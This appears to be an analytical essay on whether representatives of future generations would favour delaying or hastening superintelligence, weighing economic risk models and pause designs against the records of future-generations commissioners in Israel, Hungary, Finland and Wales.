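In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests ways to stop this generation from settling too much. He warns that he has not examined them in depth and that some may turn out to be harmful. They include:

- preventing autocracy, for example by requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups and by having armies buy AI from several suppliers;
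- delaying claims to resources in space, because whoever took them first might keep them for ever;
- making major new laws and institutions temporary, so that they end unless a later vote renews them;
- slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve their successors, so that people have time to react.

A proxy for future generations could set more conditions for a launch than the Statement on Superintelligence does. The Statement's two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, would not stop a popular government from using a safe system to stay in power permanently. To protect later generations' freedom, a proxy could also demand that no single office control the system, and that any powers the government gives the system expire unless a later legislature renews them.

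Temporary arrangements have some precedent. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought no society could make a perpetual law and that every law should expire after 19 years.

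Jefferson's principle counts against a permanent ban on superintelligence as much as against a permanent AI constitution. Such a ban would decide the question for people in 2190 without asking them. A later legislature could repeal an ordinary ban, so the greater worry is how a ban is enforced. MacAskill thinks countries could one day have AI systems enforce treaties indefinitely, and a ban enforced that way would itself be lock-in. Soares doesn't want delay for its own sake, and would prefer a short period of reflection if it were enough.

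If a ban expired after 19 years and the legislature were too divided to renew it, companies could launch superintelligence without anyone having decided to let them, and nobody could reverse the result. A safer law would require regular votes on the ban but keep it in force until a majority lifted it. Deadlock would then prolong the delay, which a later majority could still end.

### Whether people could end a delay

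A delay preserves later generations' freedom only if they can end it. Bostrom's 2026 paper gives several reasons to doubt that they could. Leaders might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is more worried about a single international body with wide discretion over timing, which a strictly enforced global delay might require.

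A longer delay could also be more dangerous to end. Bostrom points out that if computer chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ends. Later generations would still have the legal power to launch, but their options might be worse than those people have today. To prevent this, a proxy might have to support limits on chips as well as on AI systems, which would require still more enforcement.

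The case for delay also depends on which countries wait. MacAskill's proposals for preventing a world run by autocracies include accelerating AI development in democracies as well as slowing it in autocracies. If one democracy stopped alone, an autocratic rival might launch superintelligence first and lock in its own rule. A proxy who cared about freedom might therefore oppose a delay by one country but support the same delay by several. MacAskill thinks the United States and China could both want to slow an intelligence explosion because it would threaten their leaders' power. One country could begin by limiting how many power stations it builds each year, and the other could follow.

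Even a delay that later generations can end is irreversible for the future people who are born and die while it lasts.

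## The case that proxies would favour development

Future generations include people who would be born and die during a delay, and a proxy representing them might favour building superintelligence. They would face the risk of other disasters and go without the cures and wealth that superintelligence might bring. Some future people may exist only if superintelligence is built. A proxy might also doubt that a pause would go as planned.

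### Disasters during the wait

The proxy who waits 29 years in Binder's example assumes a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The waiting rule gives very different answers if that risk is higher. The table shows which wait gives humanity the best chance of surviving if launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk.

| Background risk a year | The same risk over a century | Wait if launch risk falls 1% a year | Wait if it falls 10% a year | Wait if it falls 50% a year |
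|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| 0.5% | 39% | none | 14 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 63% | none | 8 years | 4 years |
| 2% | 86% | none | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3% | 95% | none | none | 2 years |

If background risk is 1 per cent a year and launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the proxy waits about 8 years and launches at a risk of almost 9 per cent. If launch risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, she should launch at once, and even a background risk of 0.25 per cent a year would justify that. So a proxy who thinks that engineered disease or war threatens humanity every year, and that safety research is achieving little, could want superintelligence now for the sake of future people.

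But a background risk of 1 per cent a year is very high. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, relies on much lower estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. McAleese estimates that these and similar dangers total about 0.003 per cent a year. He guesses that a superintelligence created today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and that each year of safety research would reduce it by about 1 percentage point. That reduction is roughly 300 times the background risk added by waiting a year.

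Future technologies are a larger danger. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Other new technologies bring the total to about 8 per cent, or 0.09 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly over the century, so a proxy who accepted Ord's figures would wait about 30 years for superintelligence.

The danger may not be spread evenly, however. If superintelligence comes first, humanity goes through one dangerous transition and then has help with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. If it comes last, humanity has to survive those technologies without that help and then survive superintelligence too. Bostrom expects background risk to rise, and he thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons or set off a major war. A proxy who believed such weapons were five years away might accept a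 substantial launch risk to get superintelligence first.

Advocates of caution reply that governments can deal with the other technologies directly, by slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up vaccines and other defences. This policy is called differential technological development. McAleese leans towards some delay, though not for centuries. He thinks humanity should hurry only if each year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 per cent to existential risk. On his own figures the threshold should be 2 per cent, because half the futures destroyed by a background disaster would have ended anyway when superintelligence was launched.

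To settle this, a proxy would need to know the yearly chance of a disaster from which humanity could never recover, and how much of that danger superintelligence would remove. A pandemic that killed a billion people wouldn't count as such a disaster if the survivors rebuilt.

### Growing out of danger

Some economists argue that faster economic growth can make humanity safer. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that people may be living through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. In his model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances of survival in the long run.

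In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), each level of technology has its own yearly chance of catastrophe, so the total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level. If it takes 100 years to get through a dangerous stretch at 0.2 per cent a year, the total risk is 18 per cent. Getting through it in 50 years cuts the risk to just under 10 per cent. If no safe level lies ahead, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Staying at one level for ever also ends in catastrophe, because the yearly risk never goes away. Sending the world back to 1924 might lower that risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

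Rising wealth is a reason to expect a safer future. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more for safety. The yearly risk then rises for a time and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which the risk today is about 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

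In Binder's example, waiting the first ten years cuts launch risk by 13 points, so a gain of 0.7 points is small by comparison. The simulation also speeds up every technology equally, whereas a proxy has to decide about only one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speed may not help when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Speed makes no difference if a series of risky experiments has the same total risk however quickly scientists run it, and it makes things worse if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous. Hurrying a launch would probably make it more dangerous, since it leaves less time for safety research.

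Critics also doubt that wealth will bring safety. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets this objection. In a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of a rival can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. In another, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a reader pointed out that if the risk ahead rises high enough before it falls, it might be better not to go on.

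That reader can't recommend stopping for ever, but a proxy could consistently ask for a pause of a few decades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure would overturn their result. It would help to know whether countries spend more on preventing catastrophes as they get richer, and whether they keep doing so when a rival does not.

### What people born soon would gain

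Cures and wealth are the most obvious things a proxy could want for the next few generations. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk they would justify. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. The growth rate is ten times the risk, so using the AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six years' consumption. That figure rises as people get richer, and Jones's results depend heavily on how fast it rises.

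- If every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, the figure doesn't reach ten until consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction.
- If extra consumption loses its appeal faster, as economists often assume, the figure reaches ten after 4.5 years. Consumption is then 57 per cent higher, and people have taken a 4 per cent risk.

If the AI's yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should stop using it at once on either assumption.

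Longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does. Jones's second model assumes that humanity takes the whole risk on the day it adopts AI. If the value of extra consumption falls at the faster rate, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent.

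Unlike Bostrom's model, Jones's model counts people not yet born, and Jones tries giving the future more weight. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk then falls towards zero, because people are risking a longer future. If AI brings infinite consumption and also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent. The figure is this high partly because the model assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. A proxy who expected every later generation to live twice as long would therefore have a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban.

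This is a much weaker reason to oppose a delay. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and he notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. If humanity lasts ten thousand years and superintelligence doubles lifespans, waiting thirty years loses 0.15 per cent of all the life to come. A proxy for future generations should accept that loss if the delay cuts extinction risk by even slightly more.

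Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Growiec and Prettner (2025) begin from a similar starting point in *The Economics of p(doom)* but reach a more cautious result. They find that a rational individual would put substantial resources into reducing extinction risk, and in some cases would prefer not to develop such AI at all.

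The next people to be born have more reason to hurry than later generations do. Suppose a proxy serves only babies due in the next few months, most of whom will exist whatever is decided. Using the worldwide life expectancy at birth of about 73 years, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about six years when launch risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. This is longer than the eight months that suit the average living person, but much shorter than 29 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, this proxy would launch at any risk below about 95 per cent.

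Most children born during a 29-year wait for superintelligence would live to see it end. A century-long wait would be much worse for children born during it, because most of those born in the first two decades would die before it ended. They would lose less if AI systems well short of superintelligence could find many of the same cures.

Faster progress could also harm later generations. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that its value depends on whether progress affects when humanity ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, faster progress gives people longer to enjoy what they achieve, but if progress itself causes the end, faster progress brings it sooner. In Ord's example, an invention leads to extinction shortly after its discovery, so humanity loses a year by reaching it a year early. He thinks people know too little about which case holds, and suggests that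 they might instead change which kinds of progress come first.

### People who would exist only with superintelligence

Superintelligence might make it possible to settle other planets or to create digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. If these future people would have good lives, a proxy who takes the impersonal view seems bound to count them. She opposes extinction largely because it would prevent good lives, and a permanent ban on superintelligence might do the same. She would need to explain why digital people's lives matter less if she wanted to ignore them.

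Digital people could far outnumber biological ones. If humans have 80 trillion years of life still to come, the round figure used earlier, and digital people would live a thousand times as many, a permanent ban would forfeit 99.9 per cent of all future years of life. Even if the proxy saw only a 1 per cent chance that a digital mind could be conscious, digital people would account for ten times as many expected years of life as biological ones.

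This is a strong argument against banning superintelligence but a weak one for hurrying. A launch that killed everyone would usually also prevent the digital people from ever existing, and they would lose far more from that than from a few decades' delay. A proxy who counted their interests would still want launch risk to be low, and would object mainly to a ban that could never be lifted.

Some people think a proxy should not count potential people. A reviewer of Ord's book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books asked why the living should make sacrifices for potential people who will not exist unless someone creates them, and warned that giving the whole future its full weight threatens to make the living "moral slaves" to it.

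This objection also weakens the argument for caution, because most of the people extinction would prevent from existing are themselves only potential. A proxy who ignored everyone whose existence depends on the verdict would represent only the babies already on the way, whose interests, on the figures above, would favour a launch in about six years. Someone who wants a long delay therefore can't dismiss digital people just because they might never exist.

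If a digital person could enjoy life and suffer as a human does, it is hard to see why a proxy should count possible humans but not possible digital people. Bostrom leaves digital minds out of his 2026 paper because they are harder to analyse, though he thinks they are important.

A better objection is that most proxies protect people from the effects of a decision, whereas a proxy for digital people would campaign for a decision that would create them. A company that hoped to profit from digital minds could claim to speak for them in the same way, and nobody could contradict it. A government would also want to know whether a computer can have experiences before giving digital people a proxy, and no one has a reliable test for that.

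### Pauses that do harm

A proxy who wanted a long delay might still oppose the particular pause being proposed. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

A pause could make development more dangerous by driving it underground or to less cooperative countries. If the law exempted national security, the work might shift from companies to the military, and Bostrom fears that military projects would be less open, more focused on destructive uses and perhaps less competent at safety. Suppose each year of a pause carries a 2 per cent chance that a secret project launches a system with a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone. This adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly danger of waiting, enough to cut a 29-year wait to about 7 years.

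Advocates of caution can reply that reckless developers exist without a pause too, and that competition makes them more reckless. Secret projects may also be hard to hide. Gan points to research suggesting that outsiders can detect and monitor the computing power behind advanced AI. Bostrom himself thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Whether a pause could be enforced depends largely on how small a project could be and still reach superintelligence. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a project that needs a huge data centre, but if a few thousand hidden chips are enough, a pause could leave the launch of superintelligence to whoever cheats.

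Computing power could also build up during a pause in AI development. Bostrom fears this could cause a sudden leap when the pause ends. McAleese worries that cheaper chips would let many more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford safety teams. In the worst case, anyone could build it on a personal computer.

Gan's model shows how the same build-up could make a late start safer. If computing power quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can keep to its original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research and serving customers. In one version of this plan, the lab works only on safety at first and then follows the original pace. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to meet its safety limit, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per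 cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had from AI services over five years.

But the lab has to keep to its original pace even though it has the computing power to go much faster. Gan's model represents a rival only as a limit on how late the lab may be. The build-up therefore helps future people if a regulator can control how labs use their chips after the pause, and otherwise endangers them.

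A pause may also come too early to be useful, and people may then decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one, when researchers could study a nearly finished system. Gan estimates that an early pause lowers the risk almost as much as a later one, which weakens this objection, but he does not model how the public would react.

For people who would exist only with superintelligence, the worst pause is one that governments keep extending for ever. In the waiting rule, a permanent pause has the same effect as a background disaster, because either one prevents a successful launch. If the pause has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming permanent, the proxy's best wait again falls from 29 years to about 7. If she can't choose a shorter pause, the 29-year one is still better than launching today as long as its total chance of becoming permanent is below about 17 per cent.

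A cautious proxy could answer that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. Even a very long ban might be no worse than an early launch. At a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving a 200-year ban, compared with 80 per cent for a launch today that carried a 20 per cent extinction risk. If research during the ban made the eventual launch almost safe, waiting would be the better choice.

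How easily a pause could end depends on who imposes it. A leading developer that slows down on its own can wait only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom thinks any lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent if it grew out of a mass movement against AI than if officials introduced it for practical reasons. A strictly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of permanence, because development could not continue in any country. To estimate that risk, a proxy could look at how often governments have lifted bans on other dangerous technologies once researchers had made them safer.

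## What commissioners and ombudspersons for future generations have done

Several governments have appointed officials to represent future generations, and their records give some evidence of how such officials behave and how governments respond to them. These officials have worked mainly on pollution, transport, health and public budgets. The Welsh commissioner has also taken a position on AI data centres, the closest any of these offices has come to addressing superintelligence.

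### Israel's commission

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 by amending the law that governs its own work. The Speaker appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to lead it for five years. His remit included health, education, the economy, technology and the environment, but not defence. He could attach a written opinion to any bill in these fields and demand information from public bodies.

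Shoham had no veto, but he could delay a bill because the Knesset's committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinions. Shoham and Nira Lamay, who worked with him, later described this power to delay as an important part of the commission's influence. A government facing a fixed budget deadline had a strong reason to negotiate with him. It is harder to say which laws he changed, because much of what is known about the commission comes from the people who ran it.

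Shoham did not persuade the Knesset to keep the office. Members complained that it cost too much and had too much authority to interfere in their work. When his term ended in 2006, they appointed no successor and the commission lapsed.

### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in 2007 by amending its 1993 law on ombudsmen. The post carried a six-year term and required a two-thirds vote in parliament. In 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer.

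Fülöp's main task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. He could investigate complaints, inspect sites and documents, and comment on bills. He could also tell a polluter to stop, and could go to court if the polluter refused. His powers over individual projects were much stronger than Shoham's.

One of Fülöp's better-known cases concerned a straw-burning power plant planned at Szerencs, in the Tokaj wine region, which is a UNESCO World Heritage site. He objected, and the plant was never built. Local winemakers had also opposed it, so his objection may not have been what stopped it.

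He failed to defend his own office. After winning two-thirds of the seats in 2010, the governing alliance wrote a new constitution and merged the separate ombudsmen into a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Since January 2012, the official responsible for future generations has been one of the commissioner's deputies. The deputy can issue warnings and propose investigations, but the commissioner decides whether to open them. The same reform made the ombudsman for national minorities a deputy too, so the government was not singling out future generations.

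### Finland's committee

Finland gave the job to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future began as a temporary body in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on a long-term question and the committee's 17 members reply. They also study the good and bad effects of new technologies. They don't usually handle bills, so they have little chance to stop or delay anything. They also answer to living voters, so they are closer to representatives of people who care about the future than to proxies for future people.

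### The Welsh Act and its commissioner

According to Wales247, Wales has the only commissioner for future generations whose office is based on its own law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act became law in 2015, and most of it took effect in April 2016. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, must now set objectives that contribute to seven national goals. They must also try to meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs.

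The goals grew out of a national consultation in 2014. Business News Wales reports that more than 5,000 people took part, which is fewer than 1 in 500 of the population. The commissioner's instructions therefore reflect what some people living then wanted for future generations.

Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. They therefore choose the person who will judge their record, although a single seven-year term gives that person some independence. Sophie Howe was the first commissioner, and Derek Walker succeeded her in March 2023.

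The commissioner can give advice, carry out research and review how a public body applies the Act. The review, under section 20, is the strongest of these powers. It can lead to recommendations, which the body must take all reasonable steps to follow. The body can still refuse if it has a good reason or prefers another course, provided it publishes its response. The commissioner can't halt a project, delay a bill or fine anyone.

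### What the Welsh commissioners have changed

Howe's best-known intervention was against the Welsh Government's plan for an M4 relief road around Newport, which was to cost more than £1 billion. Howe argued that the road would fail future generations. A planning inspector recommended building it, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019. He cited both its cost and the environmental damage, so Howe's opposition probably contributed to the decision but did not determine it.

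The dispute continued after the victory. In October 2026, before a new government announced its plans for the motorway, Walker urged it not to "take Wales backwards", as Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. A proxy who persuades one government not to build something may have to persuade the next one too. A proxy who wanted to delay superintelligence would have to keep winning that argument, because losing it once would end the delay permanently.

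The commissioners have had less influence over health spending. Walker's five-year report in 2025 described cuts to preventive health measures as "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. In February 2026, he told the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) that budget-setting was perhaps the area that had most frustrated both him and Howe. He said the office had advocated prevention for ten years without having the impact it wanted. When the committee's chair asked whether the health service had grasped the point, he could name only one health board closely involved in his work on preventive budgets.

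Walker's office gives a more favourable account in *Cymru Can* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026), a briefing for the government that took office after the May election. By then, public bodies had adopted 22 per cent of the 50 recommendations in his 2025 report and accepted another 30 per cent. Every local partnership of public services was working on a climate risk assessment, up from half before the report. These are real changes in what officials do, but the assessments will protect people from floods only if someone acts on them.

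Another achievement in the briefing is a 38 per cent increase in public bodies with Real Living Wage accreditation, which commits them to paying a voluntary rate above the legal minimum. Only 13 bodies had it when Walker published his report, so the increase amounts to about five. Most of the direct benefit goes to people already at work. Walker argues, reasonably, that poverty does lasting damage, but the example shows how easily a broad mandate for future generations can become a programme for people alive today.

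Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, told the committee that his team had provided 825 pieces of advice and support in the first three quarters of the year. His summary of the full year, *A Year of Impact, Powering Change*, counts 492 occasions of expert advice. The two figures presumably measure different things, and neither shows how often the advice changed a decision, so they are not much help in judging influence.

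The Auditor General for Wales also examines how public bodies apply the Act, and is a more independent judge. In 2025, the audit office found that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". It had seen good examples, but also bodies that gave the Act little or no explicit consideration, and it singled out the health system. Hutt (2026), the minister who answered Walker's recommendations for the previous government, wrote that the Act "underpins everything we do". The auditor's finding deserves more weight, because ministers have an interest in saying that they follow their own law.

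Researchers could eventually ask the people for whom the Act was written whether Howe was right about the motorway, much as Baumann suggested surveying people about decisions made decades earlier. Wales247 reports that more than 220,000 babies have been born in Wales since the country appointed its first commissioner. Researchers could start surveying them in 2032, when the oldest will reach 16, the voting age for Senedd elections.

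### AI in the commissioner's work

AI has been one of Walker's areas of focus since he published his strategy for 2023 to 2030. According to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), the strategy aims to use AI to improve healthcare, transport and education, in ways that support human rights and fairness. It also notes that almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills, and that automation puts younger people and women at greater risk. These concerns are about AI as a tool in public services and the workplace, and a proxy worried about extinction would have started with different ones.

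Heledd Morgan, a director in Walker's office, told the Senedd committee in February 2026 that AI had been "a bit of a challenge" because the office had limited capacity. Public bodies were keen to work on food, another of the office's areas of focus, and others were already working on AI, so her team had concentrated on bringing people together. It had recommended that the Welsh Government set up a dedicated AI resource, which became an Office for Artificial Intelligence. The commissioner's staff joined an advisory group and helped shape guidance, and Walker contributed to an online course about AI for public servants. Morgan wanted officials to balance prosperity and other opportunities against environmental damage and Wales's responsibilities to the rest of the world.

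The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026*, published in July 2026, has a three-page chapter called "AI & the Future", which follows five pages on food. Commissioner Walker's summary of the report mentions his successes on food policy but doesn't mention AI.

The foreword to the annual report is written in the voice of Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050. She thanks today's adults for clean air and for making sure people have enough to live well. Ameerah would be born around 2040, only 14 years after the report. The Act's seven goals also describe the Wales people hope to see by 2050. A commissioner who keeps Ameerah in mind has good reasons to care about rivers, diets and wages, but may think much less about people in 2190, who are the main concern in the case for a long delay. His legal duty is also to future generations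 in Wales, whereas launching superintelligence would affect everyone.

### The call to pause data centres

Data centres hold the computers that train and run AI systems. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) reports that Wales had 154 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, more than anywhere in Great Britain outside London. Wales also has two AI Growth Zones, areas that the UK government has chosen for AI infrastructure. Rebecca Evans, economy secretary in the previous Welsh government, called investment by Microsoft and Vantage Data Centres "transformative" and described AI infrastructure as a "necessary precondition for our future economy", according to the Caerphilly Observer.

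Opposition to data centres grew during 2026. Friends of the Earth's *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026) is a petition against new approvals, on the grounds that data centres use huge amounts of power and water and worsen extreme heat and air pollution. In September, the Labour politician Andy Burnham said he would not "go as far as a moratorium" because data centres could attract investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

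Walker then called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards were in place, and for decisions about them to comply with the 2015 Act (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, published 21 November). Two weeks later, the countryside charity CPRW supported him, calling for approvals to stop until the centres' combined effect on the environment could be fully assessed (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

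These reasons concern planning and the environment, not superintelligence. A data centre that ran on wind power and recycled its water might satisfy every such safeguard, and a company could still use it to train a system that nobody could control. A proxy worried about launch risk would ask what developers were training there and who could shut it down.

The Welsh Government appears not to have answered publicly by early December, though ministers had already intervened in one project. In September they stopped Cardiff Council from approving a data centre on a hospital's park-and-ride site, Molloy (2026) reported in *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*. In November they "called in" the application, which means they will decide it themselves. They did so less than 24 hours before councillors were due to consider it, according to Shipton (2026) in *Huge data centre planned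 for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*. Ministers acted more than a week before Walker's call, so they can't have been responding to him.

Ministers have no legal duty to follow the call unless Walker makes it a recommendation in a formal review. He could do so in the section 20 review of energy policy he opened in July 2026. Even if ministers agreed, they would control how long the pause lasted. A government eager for investment could publish weak guidance within a few months and resume approving data centres. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence have the same weakness.

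A pause in Wales alone would also do little to slow the development of superintelligence, since companies could build in England or abroad. Similar pauses in several large countries might slow it considerably by limiting the supply of computing power. A commissioner thinking only about water and electricity would then be helping to decide when superintelligence arrives, without having considered whether later generations would want it sooner.

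### The UN envoy and the EU's work on fairness

In September 2024, UN member states took a step towards an international proxy by adopting a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to their Pact for the Future. The declaration is not legally binding, but in it the states took note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations. Earlier proposals for a UN guardian did not get that far.

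Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (February 2026) reported that the UN had created the post of envoy for future generations, inspired by Wales. It is unclear whether anyone has been appointed. An envoy could advise and persuade governments but would have no power to delay their decisions.

The UN has also kept its work on future generations largely separate from its work on AI. The dialogue where Guterres spoke in July 2026 grew out of the pact's other annex, the Global Digital Compact. An envoy would therefore need an invitation or a clear mandate to speak for future people at that dialogue.

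In December 2024, Glenn Micallef became the first European Commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, alongside youth, culture and sport. In autumn 2025, the European Commission asked a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens for recommendations on fairness between generations, which it planned to use in a strategy in 2026. A strategy can guide the laws that the Commission proposes, but it doesn't bind member states. So far, the EU has consulted citizens and made plans, but it hasn't created a proxy for future people with powers of its own. Walker's office says it has worked with Micallef and shared what it has learned from the Welsh Act.

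### Whether the offices oppose projects or promote them

These offices are best known for opposing projects such as the M4 relief road and the power plant at Szerencs. Walker has also called on the Welsh Government to end coal mining, and in November 2024 asked ministers to remove a clause that still allowed new coal licences in "wholly exceptional circumstances" (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2024).

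Much of the Welsh office's work, however, is asking public bodies to do more. Walker wants them to plan for secure food supplies, pay higher wages and spend more on preventing disease. He also supports building some things. His energy review examines how Wales can move urgently to renewable power in a way that gives communities more of the benefits, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

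The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales usually attaches conditions to his support. In *Make communities a strong part of energy plans, calls Commissioner*, he welcomed the training and apprenticeships in one proposed energy deal, but warned that energy plans must not come at the expense of community involvement, the environment or rural tourism. His office has helped public servants to use AI and has also asked for a pause on the buildings that AI needs.

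If Walker approached superintelligence the same way, he would probably ask for conditions on a launch rather than a permanent ban. That is only a guess, because a commissioner can safely support a wind farm while its details are still disputed, but a superintelligence launch may leave no chance to correct mistakes.

### Where the caution comes from

When a proxy for future generations opposes a road, there are at least three possible explanations. The road may be bad for future people, the proxy's instructions may emphasise the environment, or the government may have appointed someone who already disliked roads.

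The Welsh record suggests that the choice of person is not the main reason. Howe had been a deputy police and crime commissioner, and Walker had led an agency that supports co-operatives. Neither was a career environmental campaigner, yet both opposed the M4 relief road. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they had the same instructions and ministers from the same party appointed them. In Hungary, the influence of the person and of the mandate can't be separated, because parliament gave an environmental mandate to an environmental lawyer.

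Fülöp and Walker both spoke for future generations, but they took different positions on renewable energy projects, partly because their mandates differed. Fülöp had to protect the local environment, and he opposed the plant at Szerencs, which would have produced renewable energy by burning straw. A commissioner concerned mainly with replacing fossil fuels might have welcomed the plant. Walker's goals cover prosperity and health as well as nature, and he wants Wales to build renewable energy quickly. Local conditions also explain some of the difference, since a plant in a World Heritage site raises problems that a wind farm elsewhere may not.

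The claim that future people's own interests explain the caution is the hardest to support. To test it, one would need to see which side the proxy took when protecting the environment now would make later generations worse off overall. The M4 road is a poor test because concern for the environment and concern for later generations supported the same decision. AI could provide a better test, since a data centre takes water from a Welsh river today, but medical research done on its computers might save lives in 2050. Walker's office has said that officials should balance such benefits against the harms, but it hasn't published a calculation showing how it weighs them.

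These offices therefore provide little evidence that every proxy for future generations would want to delay superintelligence. They have been cautious about pollution, which nearly everyone expects future people to dislike. None has had to weigh a risk of extinction against a cure for ageing, or to say how many years of delay a reduction in that risk would justify.

### Whether governments abolish the stronger offices

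The two offices with the strongest powers have fared worst.

| Office | Who chooses its members | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Speaker of the Knesset | Delaying a bill while preparing an opinion | Lapsed in 2006 after one term |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Investigating polluters and taking them to court | Became a deputy's post in 2012 |
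| Wales's commissioner | Welsh ministers | Making recommendations that public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow | Still operating after ten years |
| Finland's committee | Parliament | Publishing reports and replying to the government | Permanent since 2000 |

This pattern could be a coincidence. If an office's power had no effect on its survival, there would still be a one in six chance that the two offices abolished or demoted would be the two strongest of the four. The Israeli case is better evidence than the pattern itself, because members of the Knesset complained specifically about the commission's authority to interfere. The Hungarian case is weaker evidence, because the government was reorganising all the ombudsmen.

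Governments can also close offices that have little power. The United Kingdom's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise and scrutinise, but the government closed it in 2011 to save money. The Welsh office has survived partly because it has support across parties. Minnis reports that the Act was extended to eight more public bodies in 2024, although Walker told the Senedd that his office received no extra money to work with them. According to his briefing, all parties have recommended a review of the Act, and the governing party, Plaid Cymru, has promised one, which he hopes will strengthen the law. The review could also show whether a Welsh government is willing to give the commissioner powers that might obstruct it.

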